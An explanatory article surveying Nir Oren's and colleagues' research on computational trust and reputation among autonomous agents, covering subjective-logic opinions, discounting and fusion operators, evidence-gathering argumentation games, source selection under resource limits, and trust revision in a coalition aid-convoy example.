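# Nir Oren on trust and reputation among autonomous agents

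## What trust means in this research and how it is built from evidence

Nir Oren is a professor of computing science at the University of Aberdeen. He works on multi-agent systems, in which several agents interact. An agent is any program, robot, person or organisation that acts on its own decisions. The university's page *Professor Nir Oren* lists his current posts as Dean for Research Performance and director of the interdisciplinary institute for AI and big data, and his specialisms as formal argumentation, computational trust theory and reasoning about norms. On his own page, Oren says he studies what agents, human or artificial, should believe or do when they face uncertainty and other agents that may be malicious.

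Trust becomes a technical problem once agents have different owners, because an agent that buys a service from a stranger's agent cannot inspect and repair it as the owner of the whole system could. In their survey *Trust in multi-agent systems* (2004), Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings point out that each agent will probably serve its own stakeholder's aims, that agents can join and leave when they like, and that limited computing power and bandwidth keep any agent from learning enough about the others to calculate a best response. They define trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says it will, or will reciprocate, even though it could gain more by defecting. One remedy is to design the rules of the encounter so that honesty is in each agent's interest, as some auctions do. Where the rules cannot guarantee that, each agent must estimate for itself how far to rely on the others,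 and Oren's work on trust is mainly about that estimate.

The agent that relies on another is the truster, and the agent it relies on is the trustee. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013), which Oren co-wrote, defines trustworthiness as the trustee's willingness to share information that matches the truth. It defines reputation as another agent's view of that trustworthiness, which the truster hears secondhand. In practice, the truster estimates trustworthiness from the trustee's past record, and a record of failures looks the same whether the trustee was lying or broken. The estimate is therefore best read as how likely the trustee is to do the task or report the truth, whatever the reason.

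### The coalition setting

Much of this research took place within the International Technology Alliance in Network and Information Sciences, a programme sponsored jointly by the US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) and the UK Ministry of Defence. The Wikipedia article *International Technology Alliance in Network and Information Sciences* dates it from May 2006 to May 2016. An IBM-led consortium did the work, and IBM's announcement *International Technology Alliance formed to drive joint research* (2006) put its potential value at up to $135.8 million over ten years. ARL's page *Networks and Information Science International Technology Alliance (ITA)* lists nine companies and fifteen universities as partners, including Aberdeen, and gives the purpose as the basic science behind the information networks of future coalition operations. The programme's four technical areas were network theory,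 security, sensor data processing and joint planning.

Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge funding from the two sponsors under agreement W911NF-06-3-0001. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Cooperative Agreements and Other Transactions* (2007) lists this agreement under the Alliance's name, with IBM as the awardee, a start date of 12 May 2006 and about $58.2 million of US government money for the period to January 2011.

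Trust is hard to establish in a military coalition because the partners must act together, yet each brings its own sensors, networks and security rules. An analyst from one country usually cannot inspect another country's sensor or see how a partner vets its informants. Cerutti and colleagues use a small version of this problem as their running example, in which an analyst must decide whether an area contains a certain type of weapon. The analyst has two sensors, each with a history of failure, and must judge how much to believe a report of a weapon from one of them.

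### From a record of outcomes to an opinion

Oren and his co-authors mostly use subjective logic, a formalism that records how much evidence there is as well as whether it is favourable or unfavourable. A plain success rate doesn't show the amount of evidence. If a sensor has given $r$ correct reports and $s$ wrong ones, its success rate is $r/(r+s)$, which is 100 percent for one correct report out of one and also for a thousand out of a thousand.

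Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), introduced the basic object, called an opinion. It consists of three numbers, belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, gives the conversion from counts:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The 2 is the weight of the starting assumption. With no evidence at all, the truster treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and this has the same effect on the average as having already seen one good outcome and one bad. When the truster needs a single probability, it adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief. The share is the base rate $a$, meaning the probability the truster would use if it had no evidence, so the expected value is $b + au$. With a base rate of one half this comes to

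$$E=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

which is also the mean of the Beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$, the curve that shows how plausible each success rate is after those outcomes.

| Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
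| 49 | 9 | 0.817 | 0.150 | 0.033 | 0.833 |

The last two rows show why the third number is worth keeping, since an analyst who compared only expected values would treat the two sensors as interchangeable. The first has four correct reports and no errors, and the second has 49 correct and 9 wrong. Their expected values are the same, but the first has ten times the uncertainty. If the analyst needs a source that is right at least 70 percent of the time, the Beta curve gives a chance of $0.7^5$, or about 17 percent, that the first sensor falls short, and under 1 percent that the second does. Jøsang makes the same point by noting that someone might give a probability of one half both to a coin landing heads and to Oswald having killed Kennedy, but be confident only about the coin.

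Uncertainty in this formula reflects only a lack of evidence, so two good and two bad outcomes leave as much uncertainty as four good ones, although most people would feel less sure about a sensor with the mixed record. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, later distinguished missing evidence, which they called "vacuity", from conflicting evidence, which they called "dissonance".

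### What the count takes for granted

The formula does not take the order of outcomes into account. A sensor that worked 49 times and then failed nine times in a row gets 0.833, the same as if the failures had been scattered over years, even though it will probably fail the next time an analyst relies on it. Counting outcomes this way therefore suits trustees whose behaviour is stable. A truster can give old outcomes less weight, but then it has less evidence to go on and has to guess how fast trustees change.

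Counting successes and failures also works only if agents keep the same identity. A newcomer starts at (0, 0, 1), with an expected value of one half, so any agent with more failures than successes can improve its score by leaving and returning under a new name. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of a seller who ships poor goods, takes the payment, leaves the market and rejoins it without penalty. A more patient seller could build a good record first, then use it to cheat buyers before changing its name.

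Building trust from evidence also assumes that someone can judge whether each outcome was good or bad. This is easy for a parcel delivery, but a report that a valley holds no weapons may be impossible to check, or possible to check only after the answer has stopped being useful. This assumption seems the most troublesome one for the coalition setting, because the reports an analyst most needs to weigh are often the ones nobody can check.

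### Paying for more evidence

An agent that is highly uncertain naturally seeks more evidence, but gathering it takes money, battery life, bandwidth or time. Oren approached this problem through argumentation. *Subjective Logic and Arguing with Evidence* (Oren, Norman and Preece, 2007) presents a game in which agents with opposing interests argue about the state of the world and spend resources to gather evidence as they go.

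An argument in this game is an instance of a standard pattern of reasoning, such as "an expert in the field says so, therefore it holds". Each pattern has two functions. One determines whether the premises are strong enough for the argument to apply, and the other computes an opinion on the conclusion from the opinions on the premises. Evidence comes from sensors, which can be anything that supplies an opinion, including a human witness. Each sensor has a reliability, which is also an opinion, and each set of sensors has a price for consulting it.

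The agents take turns, and on each turn an agent may advance arguments, probe sensors, or do both. Everything goes into a public store, and no one can withdraw it. No agent may probe the same sensor about the same fact twice. The game stops when a full round changes nothing. Each agent's final score is the value it assigns to the facts then held to be true, false or undecided, minus the deductions for its probes.

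The paper's example is a dispute over a bridge. Agent α supplies the steel and wants the bridge to need little of it, while agent β supplies the concrete and wants the opposite. Sandy ground calls for concrete, but an argument based on the ground being sandy applies only while belief that it is sandy is above 0.5.

1. α argues that the site is sandy and probes a sensor with reliability (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The sensor reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). α's argument has to rest on a weaker version of that report, because the sensor is fallible (the operation is called discounting), and the opinion on sand becomes (0.56, 0.07, 0.37). The argument stands.
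2. β pays for a different sensor, which reports (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). After discounting, the game merges this with the earlier reading (fusion), and the opinion on sand moves to (0.45, 0.36, 0.19). Belief is now under 0.5 and α's argument lapses.
3. α calls a geologist, whose testimony is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and whose reliability is (0.9, 0, 0.1). The same two operations bring belief in sand back up to about 0.65, and the case for concrete returns.
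4. β answers that there is rock as well as sand, and that the two together call for steel. This more specific argument displaces the argument from sand alone.
5. α replies that the site has fast water, that fast water implies mud, and that mud calls for concrete.

Neither side has anything to add after that, and whether the bridge "needs concrete" depends on how much belief the agents require for proof. (Two of the paper's printed figures are misprints. It gives the first sensor's report as (0.7, 0, 0.3), which does not produce the opinion that follows from it, and it gives the uncertainty after β's probe as 0.09, where the three numbers would not add up to 1.)

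An agent chooses its move by looking one step ahead. It lists the combinations of probes and arguments open to it, calculates the gain from each after subtracting its cost, and picks the best. This takes little computation but ignores the opponent's reply. α's opening probe, for example, supported an argument that lasted only one turn. Oren and colleagues note that a probe can even defeat the argument of the agent that made it, because the sensor's reading may conflict with what that agent believed.

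The rule also means that agents buy evidence to win. β paid for a second reading because the first favoured concrete, not because an uncertainty of 0.37 was too high to build a bridge on. Opposed interests can still serve accuracy, since each side has a motive to check what the other would rather leave alone. But no agent will check a fact that helps neither side, or that helps only a side for which the probe costs more than the win is worth, however much that fact matters to the people who will cross the bridge.

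The paper presents a design and a worked example but no experiments, so it leaves open how often such disputes end in the right answer. It lists several limits. Arguments may not form loops, which rules out "a holds if and only if b holds", and the protocol guarantees little except that the game ends. The sensors' reliabilities are given at the start, with no account of how an agent learned them. A companion paper, *Argumentation Based Contract Monitoring in Uncertain Domains* (Oren, Norman and Preece, 2007), applies the approach to contract disputes, where finding out what happened also takes resources.

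### Asking fewer sources

A truster that only wants the right answer must instead decide which sources to ask, and how many. *Strategies for Truth Discovery under Resource Constraints* (Etuk, Norman and colleagues, including Oren, 2015), funded in part by the Alliance, rejects three assumptions that trust models tended to make: that more reports always give a better estimate, that reports are independent, and that asking uses no resources. If ten sources copy from one another, the tenth report takes resources to obtain but adds almost no information. Worse, if the ten are colluding to lie, their reports look like strong agreement.

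Their method, DRIL (for "diversity modelling and reinforcement learning"), has the truster sort its sources into groups that tend to report alike. It learns which visible features go with similar reports, for instance the number and type of followers a source has on a social network, and assigns sources to groups by those features. Each group then has a trust level and a similarity level. From these the truster decides how many members of each group to ask, and it improves the decision by trial and error, with a reward after each round:

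$$\text{reward}=\lambda\left(1-\frac{|\hat\theta-\theta|}{\theta}\right)+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{cost of asking all}-\text{cost of those asked}}{\text{cost of asking all}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the true value of a quantity, such as a temperature, $\hat\theta$ is the truster's estimate, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy matters relative to cost. If $\lambda = 0.8$ and there are 100 equally priced sources, a truster that asks 20 of them and whose estimate is off by 5 percent earns $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.92$.

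Etuk and colleagues tested DRIL in a simulation with 100 sources of three types. Sources of one type gave similar reports with probability 0.8. Reliable sources reported values close to the truth, and malicious ones added an error of up to 5. The share of untrustworthy sources ranged from 0 to 90 percent. They compared DRIL with two other methods. The first, which the paper calls classical trust and reputation sampling, queries every source and discounts each report by the trust in its source. The second, adaptive stratified sampling, uses the allocation that minimizes the variance of the estimate.

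At $\lambda = 0.8$, DRIL earned significantly more reward than either adaptive stratified sampling or the strategy of asking every source. This result is weaker than it sounds, because asking everybody earns no reward for saving queries. Even a perfect estimate earns that strategy only 0.80, so DRIL could beat it on reward while being noticeably less accurate. Comparing their errors is more informative. DRIL and the ask-everybody strategy were both more accurate than adaptive stratified sampling, and the test found no significant difference between the two. DRIL therefore asked far fewer sources with no detectable loss of accuracy, although the test does not prove there was no loss.

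Two features of the set-up help DRIL. The simulated population falls into types with recognisable features, which is the structure the method looks for, but real informants may not divide so clearly. The reward also requires the truster to learn the true value eventually, even if only after the decision, which is possible in weather monitoring but not in much intelligence work. The authors argue that grouping protects against collusion, which is plausible, but the simulation held the tendency to report alike at 0.8 throughout, so it does not show how the protection changes as collusion gets stronger. Etuk, Norman and Şensoy continued the work on choosing sources with Mudhakar Srivatsa, and without Oren, in *How to trust a few among many* (2017).

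### A starting estimate for strangers

Because DRIL places a source by its features, it can place one that has never reported before. In 2010, Chris Burnett, Timothy Norman and Katia Sycara, working without Oren, used a similar idea to give a truster a first estimate of a stranger's trustworthiness. The truster learns from the partners it already knows which visible features went with good or bad behaviour, then applies the resulting stereotype to the newcomer.

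Such an estimate fits naturally as the base rate in Jøsang's formula, where it matters most in the first few encounters. If the estimate is 0.8, a stranger starts at 0.8 instead of 0.5. Three straight failures then lower the expected value to 0.32, compared with 0.2 for a base rate of 0.5. After 58 outcomes, as in the table's last row, changing the base rate can move the expected value by at most 0.033.

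A stereotype's influence on trust fades only if the truster interacts with the agent being judged. A reliable newcomer whose features match a negative stereotype starts with a low score, and a truster that always has a better-looking candidate may never choose it and so never see the outcomes that would correct the score. Agents can also share stereotypes, which could spread one truster's error to many. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013), in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, consider this sharing useful when direct experience and reputation are both scarce. They also use stereotypes to help a truster detect bias in the opinions it receives from others.

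## Weighing what other agents report

A truster that has formed an opinion of a source still has to turn the source's report into an opinion of its own. In the bridge dispute, a sensor with reliability (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) reported sand as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and discounting weakened that report to (0.56, 0.07, 0.37). This step uses a formula from Jøsang. If $T$ is the truster's opinion of the source, $C$ the source's report and $W$ what the truster ends up believing, then

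$$b_W=b_T\,b_C,\qquad d_W=b_T\,d_C,\qquad u_W=d_T+u_T+b_T\,u_C$$

The truster multiplies the report's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the source and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. A source it completely distrusts has no effect, because $W$ is then (0, 0, 1) regardless of the report.

### What discounting and fusion should do

Cerutti and colleagues started from the analyst with two fallible sensors and worked out what the analyst would want from this step. They arrived at three requirements for discounting:

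- If the source reports the statement with complete certainty, $W$ equals $T$, so the truster believes the statement exactly as much as it believes the source.
- If the source reports complete uncertainty, $W$ is complete uncertainty.
- The belief in $W$ is never higher than the belief in $T$.

They added two requirements for fusion. When the truster trusts all its sources equally, the fused opinion should be the plain average of the discounted opinions, and a source with a trust weight of zero should have no effect on the result.

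None of the eleven existing operators that Cerutti and colleagues checked satisfies either set in full. Jøsang's discounting fails only on certain reports. If the sensor above reports (1, 0, 0), his formula gives (0.7, 0, 0.3), but they want (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). They count the 0.2, the sensor's record of failure, as evidence against the statement, which makes sense if a failing sensor reports the opposite of the truth. If a failing sensor produces noise, its report carries no information, so Jøsang's formula is better.

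Jøsang's usual fusion operator, cumulative fusion, fails both fusion requirements because it adds up evidence and has no trust weights. The lack of weights matters less than it seems, because discounting has already turned a completely distrusted source's report into (0, 0, 1), an opinion with no evidence, which cumulative fusion ignores.

### The naïve operator and the opinion triangle

An anonymous referee suggested a very simple formula that meets the three discounting requirements. Cerutti and colleagues call it the naïve operator:

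$$b_W=b_C\,b_T,\qquad d_W=b_C\,d_T+d_C,\qquad u_W=b_C\,u_T+u_C$$

For the bridge sensor, it gives (0.56, 0.26, 0.18). Belief is unchanged, but about half of the uncertainty has become disbelief, so the expected value drops from 0.745 to 0.65.

If the report is (0, 1, 0), the formula gives (0, 1, 0) for every possible $T$. So if a sensor that is wrong nine times out of ten reported with certainty that a valley holds no weapons, the analyst would become certain of it too. Cerutti and colleagues point out this flaw themselves and note that discounting should generally raise uncertainty.

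With the naïve formula, the result also depends on how the analyst words the question. Suppose the sensor's report for weapons is still (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), but the analyst asks whether the area is free of them. The report becomes (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and the formula gives (0.07, 0.82, 0.11). The belief that there are weapons is then 0.82, compared with 0.56 when the analyst asks directly. Jøsang's formula treats belief and disbelief alike, so the wording makes no difference.

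Cerutti and colleagues used geometry to control how much uncertainty discounting adds. Since the three numbers in an opinion add up to 1, every opinion is a point in a triangle whose corners are complete belief, complete disbelief and complete uncertainty. A line through the trust opinion $T$ marks where belief equals $b_T$, and the third requirement limits results to the part of the triangle where belief is no higher than that. A geometric operator maps the whole triangle into that region by moving the belief corner to $T$ and keeping the uncertainty corner fixed. A report with belief 0.8 lies a fifth of the way from the belief corner to the opposite side, so its discounted version lies a fifth of the way from $T$ to that side. Its belief is therefore four fifths of 0.7, again 0.56.

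The operators in this family therefore agree on belief and differ in how they divide the remainder. The one labelled $\circ_1$ uses the widest range of directions, reaching as far as the disbelief corner. The range for $\circ_2$ stops where uncertainty would fall below that of $T$, and $\circ_3$ uses only the half of the $\circ_1$ range nearer to the uncertainty corner. Working through the definitions for the bridge sensor gives these results:

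| Operator | Report (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Report (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Jøsang's discounting | (0.56, 0.07, 0.37) | (0, 0.70, 0.30) |
| Naïve | (0.56, 0.26, 0.18) | (0, 1, 0) |
| $\circ_1$ | (0.56, 0.26, 0.18) | (0, 1, 0) |
| $\circ_2$ | (0.56, 0.26, 0.18) | (0, 0.90, 0.10) |
| $\circ_3$ | (0.56, 0.22, 0.22) | (0, 0.52, 0.48) |

So $\circ_1$ has the same flaw as the naïve operator. It will accept a certain denial whole from any source.

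The truster fuses the discounted opinions by taking their weighted average. Each source's weight is the expected value of the truster's opinion of it, $b_T+u_T/2$, which is 0.75 for the bridge sensor.

### The simulation

Cerutti and colleagues tested the operators on networks of 50 simulated agents, each with a random probability of answering truthfully. The chance that one agent could query another ranged from 5 to 25 percent. Every agent first asked each of its contacts a question with a known answer, between 2 and 29 times, and turned the counts of true and false answers into an opinion of that contact.

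A randomly chosen explorer then tried to assess the whole network. It asked its contacts about agents it did not know, discounted and fused their replies, added the newly assessed agents to its contacts, and repeated the process until it found no new agents. A contact either passed on its real opinion or made up a random one, depending on its probability of truthfulness. There were 12,500 explorations.

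The target for an agent that tells the truth with probability $p$ was the "ideal" opinion $(p, 1-p, 0)$. The study measured each opinion's error against this target as the straight-line distance between the two opinions and as the difference between their expected values. It ran a separate comparison with Jøsang's pair for each new discounting operator, paired with the weighted average, so the Jøsang figures vary slightly.

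| Operator | Median geometric distance (Jøsang's) | Median expected-value distance (Jøsang's) |
|---|---|---|
| $\circ_1$ | 0.415 (0.585) | 0.141 (0.144) |
| Naïve | 0.454 (0.608) | 0.156 (0.155) |
| $\circ_2$ | 0.457 (0.584) | 0.143 (0.142) |
| $\circ_3$ | 0.607 (0.593) | 0.163 (0.145) |

The paper reports gains of 56 percent on geometric distance and 5 percent on expected values for the new operator, $\circ_1$. These figures are scores from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, not reductions in error. The test ranks the paired differences by size, and each score is the rank total in favour of $\circ_1$ minus the total against it, divided by the sum of all the ranks. The median geometric distance fell by 29 percent and the median expected-value distance by 2 percent. Both differences are statistically significant, but the rank totals imply about 415,000 pairs, and with that many a very small difference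 will pass the test.

The larger gain is also the less informative one. With a base rate of one half, the geometric distance $d_G$ depends only on the error in the expected value, $e$, and on the uncertainty left in the opinion:

$$d_G=\sqrt{2e^2+1.5\,u^2}$$

Because the ideal opinion has no uncertainty, any uncertainty counts as error, even when the truster has good reason for it. Take an agent that is truthful 70 percent of the time. The opinion (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) has the right expected value but is 0.49 away from the ideal. The opinion (0.5, 0.5, 0) has no uncertainty and an expected value that is off by 0.2, yet its distance is only 0.28. Most of the drop from 0.585 to 0.415 probably comes from $\circ_1$ leaving less uncertainty. The study did not check whether the extra confidence was justified, for instance by testing whether the explorer's more confident opinions were also more accurate.

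The two methods perform almost equally well on expected values, which matter more for a decision. Both do better than rating every agent at one half, which would give a median error of 0.25 if the agents' true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Jøsang's operators did better on average in sparse networks, but all the new operators except $\circ_3$ improved relative to them as the number of links grew.

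The experiment changed discounting and fusion together, so its results don't separate their effects. With averaging, agreement between independent sources adds no confidence. If ten independent sensors each leave the analyst with (0.56, 0.07, 0.37), the average is the same, while cumulative fusion gives about (0.84, 0.10, 0.06). A trusted sensor with no evidence for or against a claim also lowers the average belief in it. For example, averaging (0.56, 0.26, 0.18) with an equally trusted (0, 0, 1) gives (0.28, 0.13, 0.59).

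The simulation also presents an easier problem than most real networks, because a single probability governs both how truthfully an agent answers questions and how truthfully it reports on others. In practice, an accurate sensor may be poor at assessing other sensors. Cerutti and colleagues left tests on real data for future work.

### When circumstances change

A sensor's record may come from conditions that no longer hold. In *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic*, Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013) address this by adding a second opinion that expresses the truster's confidence that the record applies to the present case. The common alternative, keeping a separate trust rating for every context, offers little help in a context the truster has not met before.

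If the analyst knows that the sensor had maintenance recently, confidence is (1, 0, 0) and the trust opinion stands. If the sensor usually fails after sandstorms and one has just passed, confidence is close to (0, 1, 0), and so is the combined opinion. If the sensor is in enemy-controlled territory, the enemy may or may not be deceiving it, so confidence is (0, 0, 1) and the analyst sets the report aside. In every case, belief is no higher than in the original trust opinion. No existing operator met all these conditions, so Cerutti and colleagues built a geometric one.

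Here complete disbelief should pass through unchanged, because it is the truster's own judgement and not a claim by a source it may distrust. But the combined opinion has to be about the sensor. A sandstorm is a reason to ignore a report of weapons, not to conclude that there are none. The paper sometimes describes the result as an opinion on the message itself, which blurs this distinction. It also leaves open how to get a confidence value from a description of the circumstances, which seems the harder part of the problem.

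### Criticism of subjective logic

Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014) object to the formalism itself. In *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, they show that Jøsang's two main operators, discounting and fusion, can give different results depending on the order in which they are applied. In their example, Alice's opinion of Bob is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Bob runs experiments on two days to see whether chocolate has medicinal qualities, and reports (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). If Alice discounts each report and then fuses them, she gets (0.314, 0.341, 0.345). If Bob fuses them first and Alice discounts the total, she gets (0.227, 0.324, 0.449). The results differ because the first method counts Alice's opinion of Bob twice. The standard remedy is to arrange the calculation so that each opinion appears once, but in some networks this requires discarding information.

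Škorić and colleagues propose to discount the evidence behind a report instead of the opinion, so that Alice's two routes give the same answer. The method has drawbacks, however. The bridge sensor's report of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) corresponds to 16 favourable observations and 2 unfavourable ones. Scaled by the truster's belief of 0.7 in the sensor, these become 11.2 and 1.4, which convert back to (0.77, 0.10, 0.14). The truster now believes the report more than it believes the sensor, which violates the third requirement of Cerutti and colleagues. A liar can also be believed simply by claiming a lot of evidence. A source trusted at only 0.1 that claims 998 favourable observations and no unfavourable ones still produces a belief of 0.98. Under Jøsang's formula, the result never rests on more evidence than the truster has that the source is right. Škorić and colleagues consider this a defect because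 most of a well-informed source's evidence is lost, but it looks like a useful limit for a truster who might be deceived.

Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) argue in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* that we cannot. They object that cumulative fusion gives no direct credit for agreement between sources, unlike Dempster's rule, the classical method for combining beliefs. Suppose two sources have each seen four good outcomes and no bad ones, so each holds the opinion (0.667, 0, 0.333). Dempster's rule gives a joint belief of 0.889, and cumulative fusion gives 0.8. Pooling the counts gives eight good outcomes and a belief of 8/10, so cumulative fusion is right if opinions stand for counts of independent outcomes. Dezert and colleagues also object that Jøsang changed the constant linking opinions to Beta curves from 1 to 2 between papers. The change affects the curves,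 but Škorić and colleagues prove that the fusion formula is the same for any positive constant.

Warren (2014), of the Australian defence science organisation, concluded in *A Critique of Three Decision Support Techniques* that subjective logic was not advisable for defence decisions. Several of the paper's counterexamples do not work. One combines a belief of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.55 to get a "probability" of 1.175, but those numbers are not a valid opinion because they add up to more than 1. A valid example has two sources, each with belief 0.6 and uncertainty 0.4, whose fused belief is 0.75. Warren sees no justification for the increase. The increase is justified if each source has three good outcomes behind it, since six out of six gives 6/8. The justification is much weaker if 0.6 is an expert's hunch, which is a fair worry about intelligence work.

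Jøsang's general answer to such disputes is that no single fusion rule suits every situation. *Categories of Belief Fusion* (Jøsang, 2018) derives cumulative fusion by adding counts and recommends it for independent evidence, such as separate fingerprint and voice checks. It recommends averaging for sources that share their evidence, such as jurors at the same trial. By that standard, cumulative fusion was the right rule for the simulation by Cerutti and colleagues, at least in its first round, because each informant had questioned the target separately. The advice is sensible but depends on the truster knowing whether its sources are independent, which it often won't in a coalition. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) corrected earlier published versions of cumulative and averaging fusion for more than two sources.

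### Discounting inside a neural network

The criticism has not displaced the original formula. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) presents it as subjective logic's discounting operator, and researchers now apply discounting to machine learning as well. In *PaTAS*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) run a second network alongside a neural network, with one trust node for each neuron. While the neuron multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results, the trust node discounts its opinion of each input by its opinion of the weight and fuses the results. Ouattara and colleagues chose averaging fusion because cumulative fusion would remove nearly all uncertainty in a layer with many inputs. As in Jøsang's formula, an unreliable weight raises uncertainty and never creates disbelief, which is contrary to the first requirement of Cerutti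 and colleagues.

The opinions about the weights come from training, where small corrections to a neuron's weights count as favourable evidence and large ones as unfavourable, adjusted for trust in the training data. In one test, Ouattara and colleagues poisoned a third of the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by adding a small patch and swapping the labels of sixes and nines. With a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, the trust score was 0.90 for an unaffected digit and 0.58 for a poisoned one. The experimenters had told the system which pixels and labels to distrust, so the test shows that the method can carry known distrust through to the right outputs, but doesn't show that it can detect poisoning.

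The score is sensitive to the cut-off between small and large corrections. On a breast cancer data set with fully trusted data, it was 0.88 at one setting and 0.62 at another. Ouattara and colleagues define the score as the degree to which a prediction rests on reliable inputs and weights, and say explicitly that it is not a probability of being correct. For example, an MNIST network trained on noisy data of unknown quality scored only 0.34 but classified 93 percent of clean test images correctly.

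## Resolving conflicts between sources and deciding what to share

Discounting and fusion deal with reports about a single statement. Reports about different statements can also contradict each other, but a truster will notice only if it knows how the statements are related. "Insurgents bombed the road" and "the road is safe" conflict because a bombed road is not safe. Şensoy, Fokoue, Oren and four colleagues addressed this problem in *Reasoning about Uncertain Information and Conflict Resolution through Trust Revision* (2013). They expressed such background knowledge as rules and used the conflicts it exposed to revise trust in each report. The International Technology Alliance, the US-UK defence programme, sponsored the work.

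### The aid convoy

In the paper's example, an aid organisation wants to move injured people from a village to a safe zone along the only road. A peacekeeping force that liaises with the organisation has a report from the local police that the road is safe. Local civilians then report that an armed group bombed it. Each report is expressed as the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

The force first discounts each report, multiplying its belief and disbelief by the expected value of the trust in its source. The civilians have been right four times out of four, which gives a trust of 5/6, or 0.83. The police have been right ten times and wrong twice, which gives 11/14, or 0.786. The force now has a belief of 0.67 that the road was bombed and 0.63 that it is safe.

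Şensoy and colleagues express the rules in DL-Lite, a logic simple enough for a computer to check against large collections of facts, and attach an opinion to each fact. If one statement implies another, belief in the second must be at least as high as belief in the first. If one statement rules out another, belief in the first counts as disbelief in the second, so the two beliefs cannot add up to more than 1. For the road they add up to 1.30. Şensoy and colleagues prove that once the program has worked out everything the rules imply, checking the facts in pairs is enough to find every conflict.

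This test catches only contradictions that are still strong after discounting. A source with no record has a trust of 0.5, so two such sources can flatly contradict each other without their discounted beliefs adding up to more than 1.

### Four ways to settle the conflict

To make the beliefs consistent, the force multiplies the civilians' discounted report by a further factor $x$ and the police's by $y$, chosen so that $0.67x+0.63y\le 1$. Many pairs satisfy this constraint, and the paper compares four ways of choosing one.

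| Method | Civilians' factor $x$ | Police's factor $y$ | Belief "bombed" | Belief "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete both reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the less trusted | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Discount by trust | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Discount by evidence | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Deleting both reports throws away everything the force has just learned. Deleting the less trusted one throws away the police report because of a gap of less than 0.05 in trust. Discounting by trust keeps both reports and sets the factors in proportion to the trust values $t_C$ and $t_P$:

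$$x=\frac{t_C}{0.67\,t_C+0.63\,t_P},\qquad y=\frac{t_P}{0.67\,t_C+0.63\,t_P}$$

None of these three methods accounts for how much evidence supports each trust value. The civilians' value of 0.83 is based on four outcomes, and the police's 0.786 on twelve. The fourth method accounts for this by calculating how many extra failures the truster would have to imagine to justify trusting a report less.

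Suppose a source has $r$ good outcomes and $s$ bad ones, and the truster wants to multiply its trust by $x$. Adding $n$ imaginary failures lowers the trust to $(r+1)/(r+s+2+n)$. Setting this equal to $x(r+1)/(r+s+2)$ gives

$$n=(r+s+2)\,\frac{1-x}{x}$$

Failures are harder to believe of a source that rarely fails. Şensoy and colleagues therefore divide $n$ by the truster's distrust of the source, $(s+1)/(r+s+2)$, raised to a power $\kappa$ that sets how much this matters. The cost of the reduction is then

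$$v\,\frac{1-x}{x},\qquad v=\frac{(r+s+2)^{\kappa+1}}{(s+1)^{\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa=0$, $v$ depends only on the number of outcomes, while with $\kappa=1$ it also rewards a clean record. The truster chooses the factors that minimise the total cost over all conflicting reports.

For the convoy with $\kappa=1$, the civilians have $v=6^2/1=36$ and the police $v=14^2/3\approx 65.3$. Any discounting beyond what consistency requires adds cost, so at the minimum $0.67x+0.63y$ is exactly 1. Setting the derivatives in balance gives

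$$\frac{x}{y}=\sqrt{\frac{36\times 0.63}{65.3\times 0.67}}\approx 0.72$$

and so $x\approx 0.647$ and $y\approx 0.899$. The force has in effect imagined about 3.3 more failures by the civilians and 1.6 by the police. The total cost is about 27, compared with 32 for the factors that discounting by trust produces.

The paper prints different factors, 0.589 and 0.961, and labels them $\kappa=1$, but they follow from $\kappa=0$ and a police record of ten good outcomes and three bad. The paper's list of sources gives that record, though the trust of 0.786 printed beside it fits ten good and two bad. Both sets of factors discount the civilians' report more than the police report.

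For the convoy, the choice of method changes which belief is higher. Deleting the less trusted report leaves the force believing that the road was bombed, while discounting by evidence makes "safe" more likely. Even then, a belief of 0.43 in a bombing would probably be enough to stop a driver with injured passengers. Someone who knows the stakes still has to make that decision, because the method only determines what to believe.

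Both discounting methods also have the odd side effect of removing all uncertainty from the force's opinion. They leave the two beliefs adding up to exactly 1, and belief in a bombing counts as disbelief in safety, so the opinion that the road is safe becomes (0.57, 0.43, 0). That looks like a result drawn from unlimited evidence, when it came from two sources with short records that contradicted each other. The uncertainty figure is therefore unusable, though the expected value can still be used.

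Supporting reports have no influence either. In the example, an allied force says the road is blocked, as one would expect after a bombing. Because this contradicts neither report, it doesn't affect how much the civilians' report loses.

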